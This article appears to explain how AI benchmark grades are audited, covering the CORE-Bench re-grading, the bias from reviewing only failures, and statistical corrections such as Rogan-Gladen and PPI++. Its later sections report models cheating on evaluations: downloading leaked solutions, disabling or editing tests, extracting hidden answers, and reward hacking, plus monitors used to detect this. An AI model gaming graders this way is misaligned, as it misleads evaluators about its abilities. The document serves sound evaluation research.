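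### The CORE-Bench re-grading of December 2025

CORE-Bench Hard, the most difficult version of the test, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper. The agent must get the code running and answer questions about the results, and it passes a task only if every answer is right. The original version had 45 tasks.

In November 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, and that some of the grades were wrong. Anthropic developed the model and so had an interest in the outcome, but the team spent three days checking the results before announcing them.

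| Scaffold | Grading | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code | After manual validation | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

Changing the scaffold added 16 passes, or about 36 percentage points, with no change to the grading. Manual validation added about 18 points. This split is approximate because the team published no manually validated score for CORE-Agent, and some of that scaffold's 26 failures may also have been graded wrongly.

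Claude Code also did not help every model. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, it raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62% and Sonnet 4 from 33% to 47%, but Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent. The team did not know why, but one of its guesses was that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code.

Nadgir and colleagues, who include members of the same team, later ran Opus 4.5 on a corrected version with 39 tasks. The model scored 89.7% with Claude Code and 82.1% with CORE-Agent, a difference of only three tasks. The faults in the old test may therefore have exaggerated the scaffold's effect. But the set of tasks had also changed, and some settings may have too, so the comparison can't show how much of the original gap came from grading.

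#### Why exact results failed

The grading problem began with a sensible precaution. Some scientific code gives slightly different results each time, so the team ran each task three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth result should fall 95% of the time. If m is the average of the three results and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary, the interval is

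m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3), or about m ± 5s.

Results of 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82 have an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the grader accepts anything from about 0.76 to 0.86. But if the code gives exactly the same result three times, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value, which the agent's answer must match to the last stored digit. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so two correct calculations can differ in the last digits. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

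The rule was therefore strictest on the tasks with the most certain answers. It could also be too lenient on tasks with noisy results. Results of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 would give an interval from about 0.50 to 1.00, which is wide enough to accept many wrong answers.

#### Eight upgrades and one removal

The team checked the agent's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and graded them all correct. Some had failed because of the interval, and others because the grader rejected a valid interpretation of the task. The team also removed a ninth task because it required a dataset from a web address that no longer worked. Both decisions are sound under the four questions if the interpretations really were valid. The announcement does not describe the eight answers individually, so readers have to trust the team's judgment on that.

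The announcement's figures are also slightly inconsistent. A score of 35 out of 45 leaves ten failures. If the team upgraded eight of them and removed another, one failure would remain and the score would be 43 out of 44, or 97.7%. But the announcement reports two remaining failures, one involving package dependencies and the other the identification of the relevant results, which matches the published score of 95.5% (42 out of 44).

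At least two explanations would reconcile the figures. The automatic grader may have passed the task that was later removed, so that the total rose from 35 to 43 and then fell to 42. An agent could have passed the task even if it was unsolvable, because in 20 of the original tasks the answer was available in a file that was already there. Alternatively, the eight affected tasks may have included one that this run had already passed, in which case the team changed only seven grades.

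The team promised to publish the specific bugs and fixes, and the later paper by Nadgir and colleagues does much of this. It reports 15 tasks with errors: seven with grading errors, four that were unsolvable, three with unclear or mistaken questions, and the one with the wrong key. It also describes the repairs and gives examples. But it does not identify the eight tasks from December, so the discrepancy remains. The discrepancy affects the score by about two points and doesn't change the conclusion that the agent had solved nearly all of the test. A list of nine task names with the old and new grades would have resolved it.

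#### One adjusted score among 49 entries

The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists this result as 77.78%, with "95.5% w/ manual validation" in brackets. None of the other 48 entries has a manually validated score. Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code is second at 62.2%, or 28 of 45 tasks. Without manual validation, the top result leads by about 16 points, but a reader who compares 95.5% with 62.2% will see a lead of 33 points.

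The page doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 would have scored under the same rulings. If it failed the removed task, its adjusted score could be anywhere from 28 out of 44 (64%), if it answered none of the eight affected tasks correctly, to 36 out of 44 (82%), if it answered all eight correctly and failed them only because of the grading. Opus 4.5 would lead either way, since it was already first on the automatic scores, but the size of its lead depends on manual regrading that the team did for only one entry. For the corrected version of the test, the researchers put their changes into the grading script, which applies them to every agent.

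### Errors that weaker agents do not reveal

The team that built CORE-Bench ran every task three times but still missed many faults, because the best agents at the time scored only about 20%. Those agents often got stuck installing compatible versions of software packages, so they seldom got far enough to report a correct answer that the grader would reject. Opus 4.5 did get that far, and it often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the one the team had expected. The team concluded that automatic grading had worked for up to about 80% of the benchmark, and that the rest needed manual checks.

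The same faults also lower a strong agent's score more than a weak agent's. Suppose the graders for eight tasks reject every correct answer. An agent that can solve 20% of those tasks loses one or two passes, while an agent that can solve 95% loses seven or eight. The weaker agent's transcripts therefore contain few wrongly rejected answers that would alert a reviewer.

Some of these faults could be found without running an agent, for example by comparing the question about the highest value with its key. Others emerged only after several capable agents had failed for no apparent reason. This happened again when Nadgir and colleagues built a companion test from papers in other fields, such as physics and engineering. They began with 30 tasks, and after an initial review they removed 12, edited eight and added six, which left 24. They then ran 12 agents on those tasks and examined the failures,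 which led them to remove five more tasks and re-grade another.

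## Why reviewing only the failures biases the score

Reviewers usually find grading faults by reading failures, as they did on CORE-Bench. Correcting failures can only raise the score, so even a reviewer who makes no mistakes will tend to produce a score that is too high. The adjusted score can be either closer to the true score than the raw score was or further from it.

### What a perfect review of the failures does

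Let p be the model's true success rate, s the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and c the share of wrong answers that it fails. The formula from Gupta and Joshi, in which p stood for the false-pass rate, then becomes

raw score = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

A perfect reviewer of the failures finds every correct answer among them, upgrades it, and changes nothing else. All the correct answers now count, and so do the false passes:

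reviewed score = p + (1 − p)(1 − c).

The second term can't be negative, so the reviewed score is never below p. It equals p only if there are no false passes.

Suppose a test has 500 tasks and a model solves 300 of them. The grader makes 15 false fails and 15 false passes, so it passes 285 of the 300 correct answers (s = 0.95) and fails 185 of the 200 wrong ones (c = 0.925). The raw score is 285 + 15 = 300 passes, or 60%, which is correct because the two kinds of error cancel out. A perfect review of only the failures adds 15 passes and raises the score to 63%. A lenient reviewer who also upgrades 20 of the 185 wrong answers raises it to 335 passes, or 67%. Of those seven extra percentage points, three come from reviewing only the failures and four from the leniency. With 5,000 tasks and the same solve rate and error rates, a perfect review of the failures would still give 63%, so a bigger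 test would not remove the bias.

### When it still brings the score closer to the truth

In the raw score, false passes and false fails partly cancel. A perfect review of the failures removes the false fails and leaves the false passes with nothing to offset them. The review therefore reduces the score's error only if the grader made more than twice as many false fails as false passes.

The invented run of 100 answers from the first section meets that condition, with ten false fails and four false passes. The true score is 60%, but the review raises the run's score from 54% to 64%, so it goes from six points too low to four points too high. A careless reviewer who found only six of the ten false fails would, by luck, have arrived at exactly 60%.

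The balance also depends on the model. A strong model gives the grader more correct answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept. Here is the grader from the 500-task example applied to models of different ability:

| True success rate | Raw score | After perfect review of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
| 40% | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| 60% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| 80% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 90.6% | 95.4% |

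For this grader, the review makes the score less accurate if the model's true success rate is below 75% and more accurate if it is above. In general, the break-even success rate is 2a / (2a + b), where a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate. Of the two MATH-500 graders mentioned earlier, the rule-based one passed no wrong answers, so its break-even rate is zero, and a perfect review of its failures gives the true score for any model. The LLM judge's false-pass rate was about twice its false-fail rate, so reviewing only its failures improves the score only for models that solve more than about 80% of the problems.

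Reviewing only the failures is easiest to justify when the grader is strict by design and the model is strong, because nearly all the grading errors are then in the failures and reviewing the passes finds little. CORE-Bench may have been close to that situation once an agent could solve almost all of it. But an evaluator usually can't know that false passes are rare without reviewing some passes, which means no longer reviewing only the failures.

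### Reviewing one of two models

The bias matters more when comparing models. Suppose two models each solve 300 of the 500 tasks, the grader makes the same number of mistakes on both, and both score 60%. If an evaluator reviews the failures of only one model, its score rises to 63%, or to 67% with the lenient reviewer. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about three points if the runs are independent. Readers might dismiss a three-point lead as noise, but a seven-point lead would look statistically significant even though the models are equally good. This can happen unintentionally, because a developer has much more reason to look closely at its own model's failures than at a competitor's.

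Reviewing the failures of every model is much fairer. The formula for the reviewed score rearranges to (1 − c) + cp, so with the grader above, a real gap of ten points appears as 9.25 points after review, compared with 8.75 points in the raw scores. A thorough review of all the models' failures can therefore improve the comparison even though it makes each score too high. The improvement depends on the grader passing the same share of every model's wrong answers. If one model exploits the grader, the review leaves all the resulting false passes in its score.

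### The same mistake in medical testing

Medical researchers ran into this problem when they evaluated laboratory tests. They ran a new test and an established one on every specimen, then used a third test to check only the cases where the two disagreed. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* describes this technique as widely used and finds that its bias is usually positive, so the new test looks more accurate than it is.

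To see how this happens, suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. The new test and the old one each detect 80% of cases and falsely flag 10% of healthy people. Their errors are independent.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 64 | 9 |
| Only the new test positive | 16 | 81 |
| Only the old test positive | 16 | 81 |
| Both tests negative | 4 | 729 |

Even if the third test sorts all 194 disagreements correctly, the researchers still count the nine healthy people with two positive results as ill, and the four ill people with two negative results as healthy. By their count, 105 people are ill and the new test detected 89 of them, or 84.8%, when the true figure is 80%. The share of healthy people the new test clears also rises, from 90% to 90.9%. If the two tests tended to make the same mistakes, they would agree on more wrong results and the bias would be larger.

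The unreviewed passes in an AI evaluation correspond to these agreements. Nobody checks them, so any errors among them count as correct results. Some cancer screening trials are an even closer parallel because they give a second test only to people whose first test was negative. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, derive formulas for this design and point out that the estimates for the second test are conditional on the result of the first. Similarly, we can't tell from a reviewer's record on failures how well that person would judge passes.

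The FDA, the US medical regulator, specifically addresses the problems with this practice in its 2007 guidance for test manufacturers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*. The guidance also warns that adding more subjects does not reduce bias. When using the most trusted method on everyone is impractical, it suggests using that method either on a random subset of all subjects, or on all the disagreements plus a random sample of the agreements. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* traces the second design to a 1998 proposal by Meier and shows how to calculate accuracy from it.

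Some researchers re-test the disagreements but leave the original results unchanged. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 results on which a new test for respiratory infections disagreed with the comparison test. A third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the comparison test in 31. Reclassifying those results would have favoured the new test, but the researchers did not reclassify any, partly because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed.

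### Correcting the score from random samples

The remedy for AI evaluations is the same, and it is simple enough to do on paper. Suppose a grader marks 1,000 answers and gives 600 passes and 400 failures. Reviewers read 100 passes and 100 failures, both chosen at random. They find five false passes and 12 false fails. So about 95% of the passes and 12% of the failures are correct answers, and the corrected score is

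0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.618, or 61.8%.

If the reviewers had read only the failures, they would have estimated the score at 64.8% (60% + 4.8%). Including the sample of passes lowers that estimate by three points.

The standard error comes from adding the uncertainty of the two samples, each weighted by the square of its share of the test:

√(0.6² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.4² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.018.

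The standard error is about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 65%. The raw score of 60% lies inside that interval, so 200 reviewed answers are too few to show that the raw score was wrong. The formula ignores that the reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 answers in the test, and correcting for this lowers the standard error to about 1.6 points. This figure measures uncertainty about these 1,000 answers only, not the variation between runs of the model.

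The sample corrects the total but doesn't identify which of the 500 unread passes are false, so most individual grades stay as they were. Overriding only the 17 wrong grades that the reviewers found would give 607 passes, or 60.7%, which differs from the raw score but is still not a good estimate of the true one. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations and found that statistical tests were still unreliable when human grades replaced only some of a judge's grades.

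#### Weighting by the chance of selection

The reviewers read one in six passes and one in four failures, so each reviewed pass represents six answers and each reviewed failure represents four. The 95 correct passes therefore represent 570 correct answers and the 12 correct failures represent 48, for a total of 618 out of 1,000, as before. The general rule is to weight each reviewed answer by one divided by its chance of selection. Without the weights, the estimate would be 107 correct answers out of 200, or 53.5%, because the reviewers deliberately read a larger share of the failures.

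This weighting rule also works when a scanner picks some of the transcripts. If reviewers read everything the scanner flagged and one in ten of the rest, each flagged transcript gets a weight of one and each unflagged transcript they read gets a weight of ten. The rule can't correct a review of only the failures, because the passes had no chance of being selected and no weight on the failures can make up for their absence.

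Choi, Kuai and colleagues point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) that the reviewed answers alone only set limits on the true score. In this example, 107 answers are known to be correct, 93 are known to be wrong, and nobody has read the other 800, so the true score could be anywhere from 10.7% to 90.7%. The narrower interval of 58% to 65% is justified only because the reviewed answers were chosen at random.

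The best way to divide the review between groups depends on how large and how mixed each group is. In the example above, 100 passes and 100 failures is almost exactly the best division, because the passes are the larger group but also the more uniform one. An equal split is inefficient when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. Most answers fell into a few of the groups. With 200 reviewed answers, the typical error was 4.6 points when they took the same number from each group and 2.5 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. The stated confidence did not have to be accurate for this to work, because they used it only to sort the answers.

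None of this protects against a lenient reviewer. If the reviewers in the 1,000-answer example had also accepted ten of the wrong answers in their sample of failures, the corrected score would have been 65.8% instead of 61.8%.

### Correcting with known error rates

An evaluator who already knows how often a grader errs can correct a score without reading any of the new answers. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is the equation for the raw score, solved for p:

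true score = (raw score − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

If the grader from the 500-task example gives a new model 80%, the model's estimated true score is (0.80 − 0.075) / 0.875, or 82.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the score and the judge's error rates. In the paper's simulations, the judge passed 90% of correct answers and failed 70% of wrong ones. A conventional 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response, the correction reduced the bias for all six models studied, but the intervals were 18 to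 27 points wide.

A selective review can bias the estimates of the grader's error rates. In the 1,000-answer example, the reviewers read a larger share of the failures than of the passes. They saw 107 correct answers, of which the grader had passed 95, and 93 incorrect answers, of which it had failed 88. Calculated directly from these counts, s is 88.8% and c is 94.6%, and the formula gives 65.5%, which is almost four points too high. When the answers are weighted to correct for the unequal shares, s and c both come out at about 92%, and the formula gives 61.8% again. FDA's guidance warns about this error in medical studies, where statisticians call it verification bias.

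#### Using one model's error rates for another

The formula is useful mainly because evaluators can reuse the error rates. Lee and colleagues show that it stays accurate when the reviewed answers contain a different share of correct ones than the answers being scored. A correction based on the share of correct answers among passes and failures does not stay accurate in that case. For example, a larger share of a weak model's passes will be false, so figures measured on a strong model don't apply to it.

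But reuse requires the grader to treat all correct answers alike and all wrong answers alike, whichever model wrote them, and graders often don't. Gupta and Joshi's example of hard and easy problems showed that error rates can differ greatly with difficulty alone.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where the correct answers are known. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher, but the raw grades from one LLM judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. The judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, where it did little better than chance.

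Fiedler recommends measuring s + c − 1 separately for each model before applying the same error rates to all of them. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. A large difference between models is a clear sign that they should not share error rates, but sharing can still distort the scores when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

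The formula divides by this same quantity, so a poor judge makes the correction unstable. When the quantity is 0.14, a one-point error in the raw score becomes a seven-point error in the corrected score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found judges that poor when they asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to predict people's votes on Chatbot Arena. With human votes for a tenth of the comparisons, the formula's 90% intervals were almost uninformative, at 76 to 96 points wide.

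### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, reviewers grade a random sample of the model's answers. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades (human minus automatic) to the raw score. This method doesn't require estimates of s and c.

Suppose the raw score on 1,000 answers is 60%, and reviewers read a random sample of 200. The grader passed 126 of these (63%), but the reviewers find six false passes and ten false fails, so 130 (65%) are correct. The human score on the sample is two points higher than the automatic one, and adding this difference to the raw score gives a corrected score of 62%. Using 65% would have been a worse estimate, because the sample has a higher share of passes than the whole test and is probably a little easier.

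This version trusts the grader fully about how easy the sample is. A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how far to trust it:

corrected score = human score on the sample + λ × (raw score on all answers − raw score on the sample).

With λ = 1 this is the basic method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the automatic grades. For pass/fail grades, when the sample is a small part of the test, the best λ is roughly the share of passed answers that are actually correct minus the share of failed answers that are actually correct. Here λ is 120/126 − 10/74 = 0.82, and the corrected score is 65% − 0.82 × 3 percentage points = 62.5%. If a grader is useless, the two shares are equal, so λ is zero and the evaluator relies on the human sample alone, which is much safer than dividing by a number close to zero.

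Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass/fail grades and large samples, no standard method is more precise than a well-tuned PPI++. They also show that this method is equivalent to estimating the share of correct answers among the passes and among the failures, then taking a weighted average. The same calculation gave 61.8% above, and here it gives 0.6 × 120/126 + 0.4 × 10/74, or 62.5% again. An evaluator with pass/fail grades can therefore use this simple arithmetic without losing precision. On the Chatbot Arena votes, these methods gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, about a third the width of those from the Rogan–Gladen formula.

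PPI++ requires reviewers to grade a separate random sample for each model. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, it put Gemma 0.9 points behind, with an interval that included the true difference. In biology, it got the direction right but estimated a lead of 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8. Even this safer method can be badly wrong when the judge is very poor at grading one of the models.

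#### How much human grading it takes

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each model or condition, and treats 15 as the minimum. The benefit of adding an automated judge depends on how closely its grades match the human ones. If the squared correlation between them is 0.4, the human grades combined with the judge are as useful as about 1.5 times as many human grades alone. At 0.6, they are as useful as about 2.3 times as many. Below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing.

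The correction can be necessary even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail grades, Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Statistical tests on the raw grades still found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. A judge can agree with people on most answers and still slightly favor one system, and with enough answers even a slight bias produces a statistically significant difference.

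A second simulation by Arawjo shows the opposite error. It compares two versions of an AI tool for practising job interviews, one of which gives users better but shorter feedback. The judge is biased towards longer feedback, so it scores the two versions almost equally, with a difference of −0.08 points out of 25. After correction with 15 human grades per version, the version with shorter feedback leads by 1.43 points, close to the true gain of 1.5.

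An automated judge does not always reduce the amount of human grading needed. Choi and colleagues compared using human grades to estimate a judge's error rates for the Rogan–Gladen formula with using the same number to grade a random sample of the model's answers directly. They tried 56 pairings of a model and a judge on MMLU-Pro, and the judge saved human effort in only six. On a second test, with questions about images, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it with the formula would have taken four times as many human grades as grading GPT-5.5's answers directly. Most of those answers were right, so a judge could be accurate overall without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

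#### Keeping the sample random

All these calculations fail if the evaluator first uses the sample for something else, such as repairing the grader. Suppose reviewers read 200 random answers, notice a pattern in the mistakes, and change the grader to fix them. The repaired grader will look better on those 200 answers than it really is, because the repair was based on them. Arawjo compares this to the manipulation of statistical tests and advises using separate answers to tune a judge and to measure it. Evaluators who repair a grader after a review therefore need a new random sample to estimate its remaining errors.

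Reviewers who find a false pass in one kind of task also tend to read more tasks of that kind, so the chance of selecting an answer depends on what they have already found. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered methods to AI evaluation assumes a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although some newer extensions allow adaptive sampling. The simple solution is to finish the random sample first, calculate the correction from it, and then read more of the tasks that look suspicious.

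### Modelling the grader's bias

A corrected total does not explain why a grader errs. For that, evaluators can fit a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a grade. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose this for LLM judges. For pass/fail grades, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader effect + model effect + (grader × model) effect.

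The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a pass and the chance of a fail. The grader effect measures how lenient the automatic grader is compared with a person, and the model effect measures how good the tested model is. The last term shows whether the grader is especially lenient towards a particular model, for example one from the same developer. This uneven leniency ruined the shared correction in Fiedler's biology comparison. Evaluators can also add factors for answer length, task or reviewer.

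The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. The ranges will be wide when there are few human grades. All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in real evaluations.

A regression can't correct for a one-sided review either. If people have re-graded only the failures, every disagreement in the data is an automatic fail that a person changed to a pass. The regression will make the automatic grader look stricter than people, even if it passes far too many wrong answers.

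## When a pass should be taken away

A reviewer who reads a sample of passes will usually find some that should not count. Downgrading them can only lower the score, so reviewing only the passes has the opposite bias to reviewing only the failures. Downgrading a pass is also more disputed than upgrading a failure. Hardly anyone objects to accepting "Paris is the capital of France" when the expected answer is "Paris", but some people would count it as a success when a model looks up the answer or exploits a flaw in the grader, because it did produce what the software checked for.

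CAISI says a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task works, so that solving it is no longer evidence of the intended ability. CAISI divides its cases into solution contamination, where the model obtains information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. A pass can also be false without cheating, because the model made a lucky guess or because its work passes the tests but would not satisfy an expert.

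### Leaked answers

Cybench's challenges come from past hacking competitions, and people often post solutions to them online. To solve a challenge, a model has to submit a secret string called a flag. *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, shows GPT-5 downloading one of these solutions, searching it for text in the format of a flag, and submitting the result. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 downloaded the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair and read how the developers had fixed the bug. A reviewer should downgrade these passes because they are no evidence that the models can find a vulnerability or fix a bug.

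Answers can also leak from inside the test. CAISI learned that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, much like the answer files in CORE-Bench. Leaked answers can raise scores substantially. According to NIST's *Background*, the evaluator Scale AI found models looking up benchmark answers online, and performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

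The opportunity to cheat is not enough to justify a downgrade. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 look at later changes to a project, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. The reviewer should find the point in the transcript where the answer leaks and check that the submission depends on it. An agent that computes a number before finding it in a results file has still done the work.

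### Fooling the grader

In CVE-Bench, an agent must attack a server through a specified vulnerability, but the grader checks only for the effect, such as the server becoming unresponsive. GPT-4o made the server unresponsive by sending it endless random data. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail under certain conditions, and it passed by disabling the check.

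Many attempts to fool a grader don't work. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring software restores the originals before grading. A solution that passes has therefore passed the real tests, so the grade should stand, although the tampering is worth recording. METR applied a similar rule in its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It re-scored an attempt as a failure only if the cheating was unambiguous and made the attempt appear successful.

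Deciding what counts as cheating can be difficult even with the whole transcript. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes agents that wrote code to read the answers to a set of programming problems, although the task contained no answers. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking (exploiting the scoring) because the model might have learned the habit in training. That makes sense in a study of behaviour, but the attempts would not justify changing a grade, because the agents gained nothing from them.

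Sometimes cheating is a sign of a broken task. *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking in programming, includes nine ambiguous problems. For some of them, the expected output is an arbitrary choice that the problem statement doesn't reveal, so it is very hard to pass without copying the expected outputs into the code or changing the tests. The paper reports that models cheated much more often on these problems. A reviewer should reject passes gained by cheating and also remove the problems for every model, because an honest attempt would almost certainly have failed.

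### How CAISI found and confirmed its cases

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used three reviewer models, as NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains. The reviewers received a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10, gave a justification, and listed the relevant messages so a person could find them. A separate flag marked cheating that directly led to a pass. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people checked every reported case of successful cheating.

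Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. It occurred in 0.3% of transcripts on Cybench, 0.3% on SWE-bench Verified (0.1% from looking up newer code and 0.2% from gaming the tests), and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. CAISI calls these figures lower bounds because the reviewer models may have missed cases.

A low average rate of test gaming can hide differences between models. CAISI searched the transcripts of five models on 498 SWE-bench tasks and found five cases of successful test gaming, all from o4-mini. Downgrading them would lower o4-mini's score by one percentage point without changing the others. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in a few of the 15 tasks. Repairing those tasks makes more sense than downgrading each answer, because the next model is likely to find the loopholes too.

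### Lucky guesses

Every model CAISI examined on Cybench guessed a flag at least once, and no guess succeeded. Guessing works much better when there are few possible answers. A model that can correctly answer 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%.

It is usually a mistake to correct for lucky guesses one answer at a time. One model may write that it is guessing while another gives only a letter, so downgrading visible guesses penalizes the models that are most open about their reasoning. It is fairer to estimate how much luck adds to every model's score, or to rewrite the questions so that guesses rarely succeed.

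Tasks that require a procedure are an exception. A CORE-Bench agent that never produces the graph and guesses that the highest line is blue has not done the task, even if the line is blue.

### Three time horizons for one model

If a model cheats often, how evaluators score the cheating can determine the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, Sol made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

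METR reports its results as a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. METR has an agent attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, six times each. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the agent itself needs.

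A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. A few changed grades can move that point substantially. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, a monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. Downgrading those 14, less than 4% of the attempts, cut the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR also read many failed attempts and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the horizon to about 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR called this procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failures.

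For Sol, the choice mattered far more:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two, and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 60% if the evaluator discards them. Discarding them assumes that the model would have solved those five tasks as often as the ones it attempted honestly, so 60% is too high if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Discarding also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

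Under METR's usual process, language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious attempts. Several human reviewers then check these attempts and decide the final grades. Readers can see how much the result depends on these decisions, but they can't check them because the post on Sol does not report how many attempts the reviewers downgraded or how often they disagreed.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and even the interval around the lowest estimate extends well past that. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

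Counting the cheating attempts as failures is the best choice for a headline figure, partly because METR had used that rule before it saw Sol's results. That figure probably underestimates Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help with the 16-hour limit, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score cheating attempts.

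### Running the task again without the leak

A new attempt can show whether the model needed the leaked answer. Anthropic did this for some of its results on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require searching the web. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, records that in March 2026 an improved detection system found unintended solutions that the original one had missed. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It marked the flagged answers wrong if a single agent had produced them, but blocked the leaks and reran the questions if several agents had worked together.

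| Model and setup | Answers flagged | Treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | Marked wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again, 8 correct | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | Marked wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | Run again, 5 correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

Across both models, the agents answered 13 of the 22 repeated questions correctly without the leak. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus's flagged multi-agent answers wrong, the score would have fallen to 85.94%, and most of that fall would have been an overcorrection. In the last row, the drop in the score corresponds to seven wrong answers, but six of the 11 were wrong on the second attempt.

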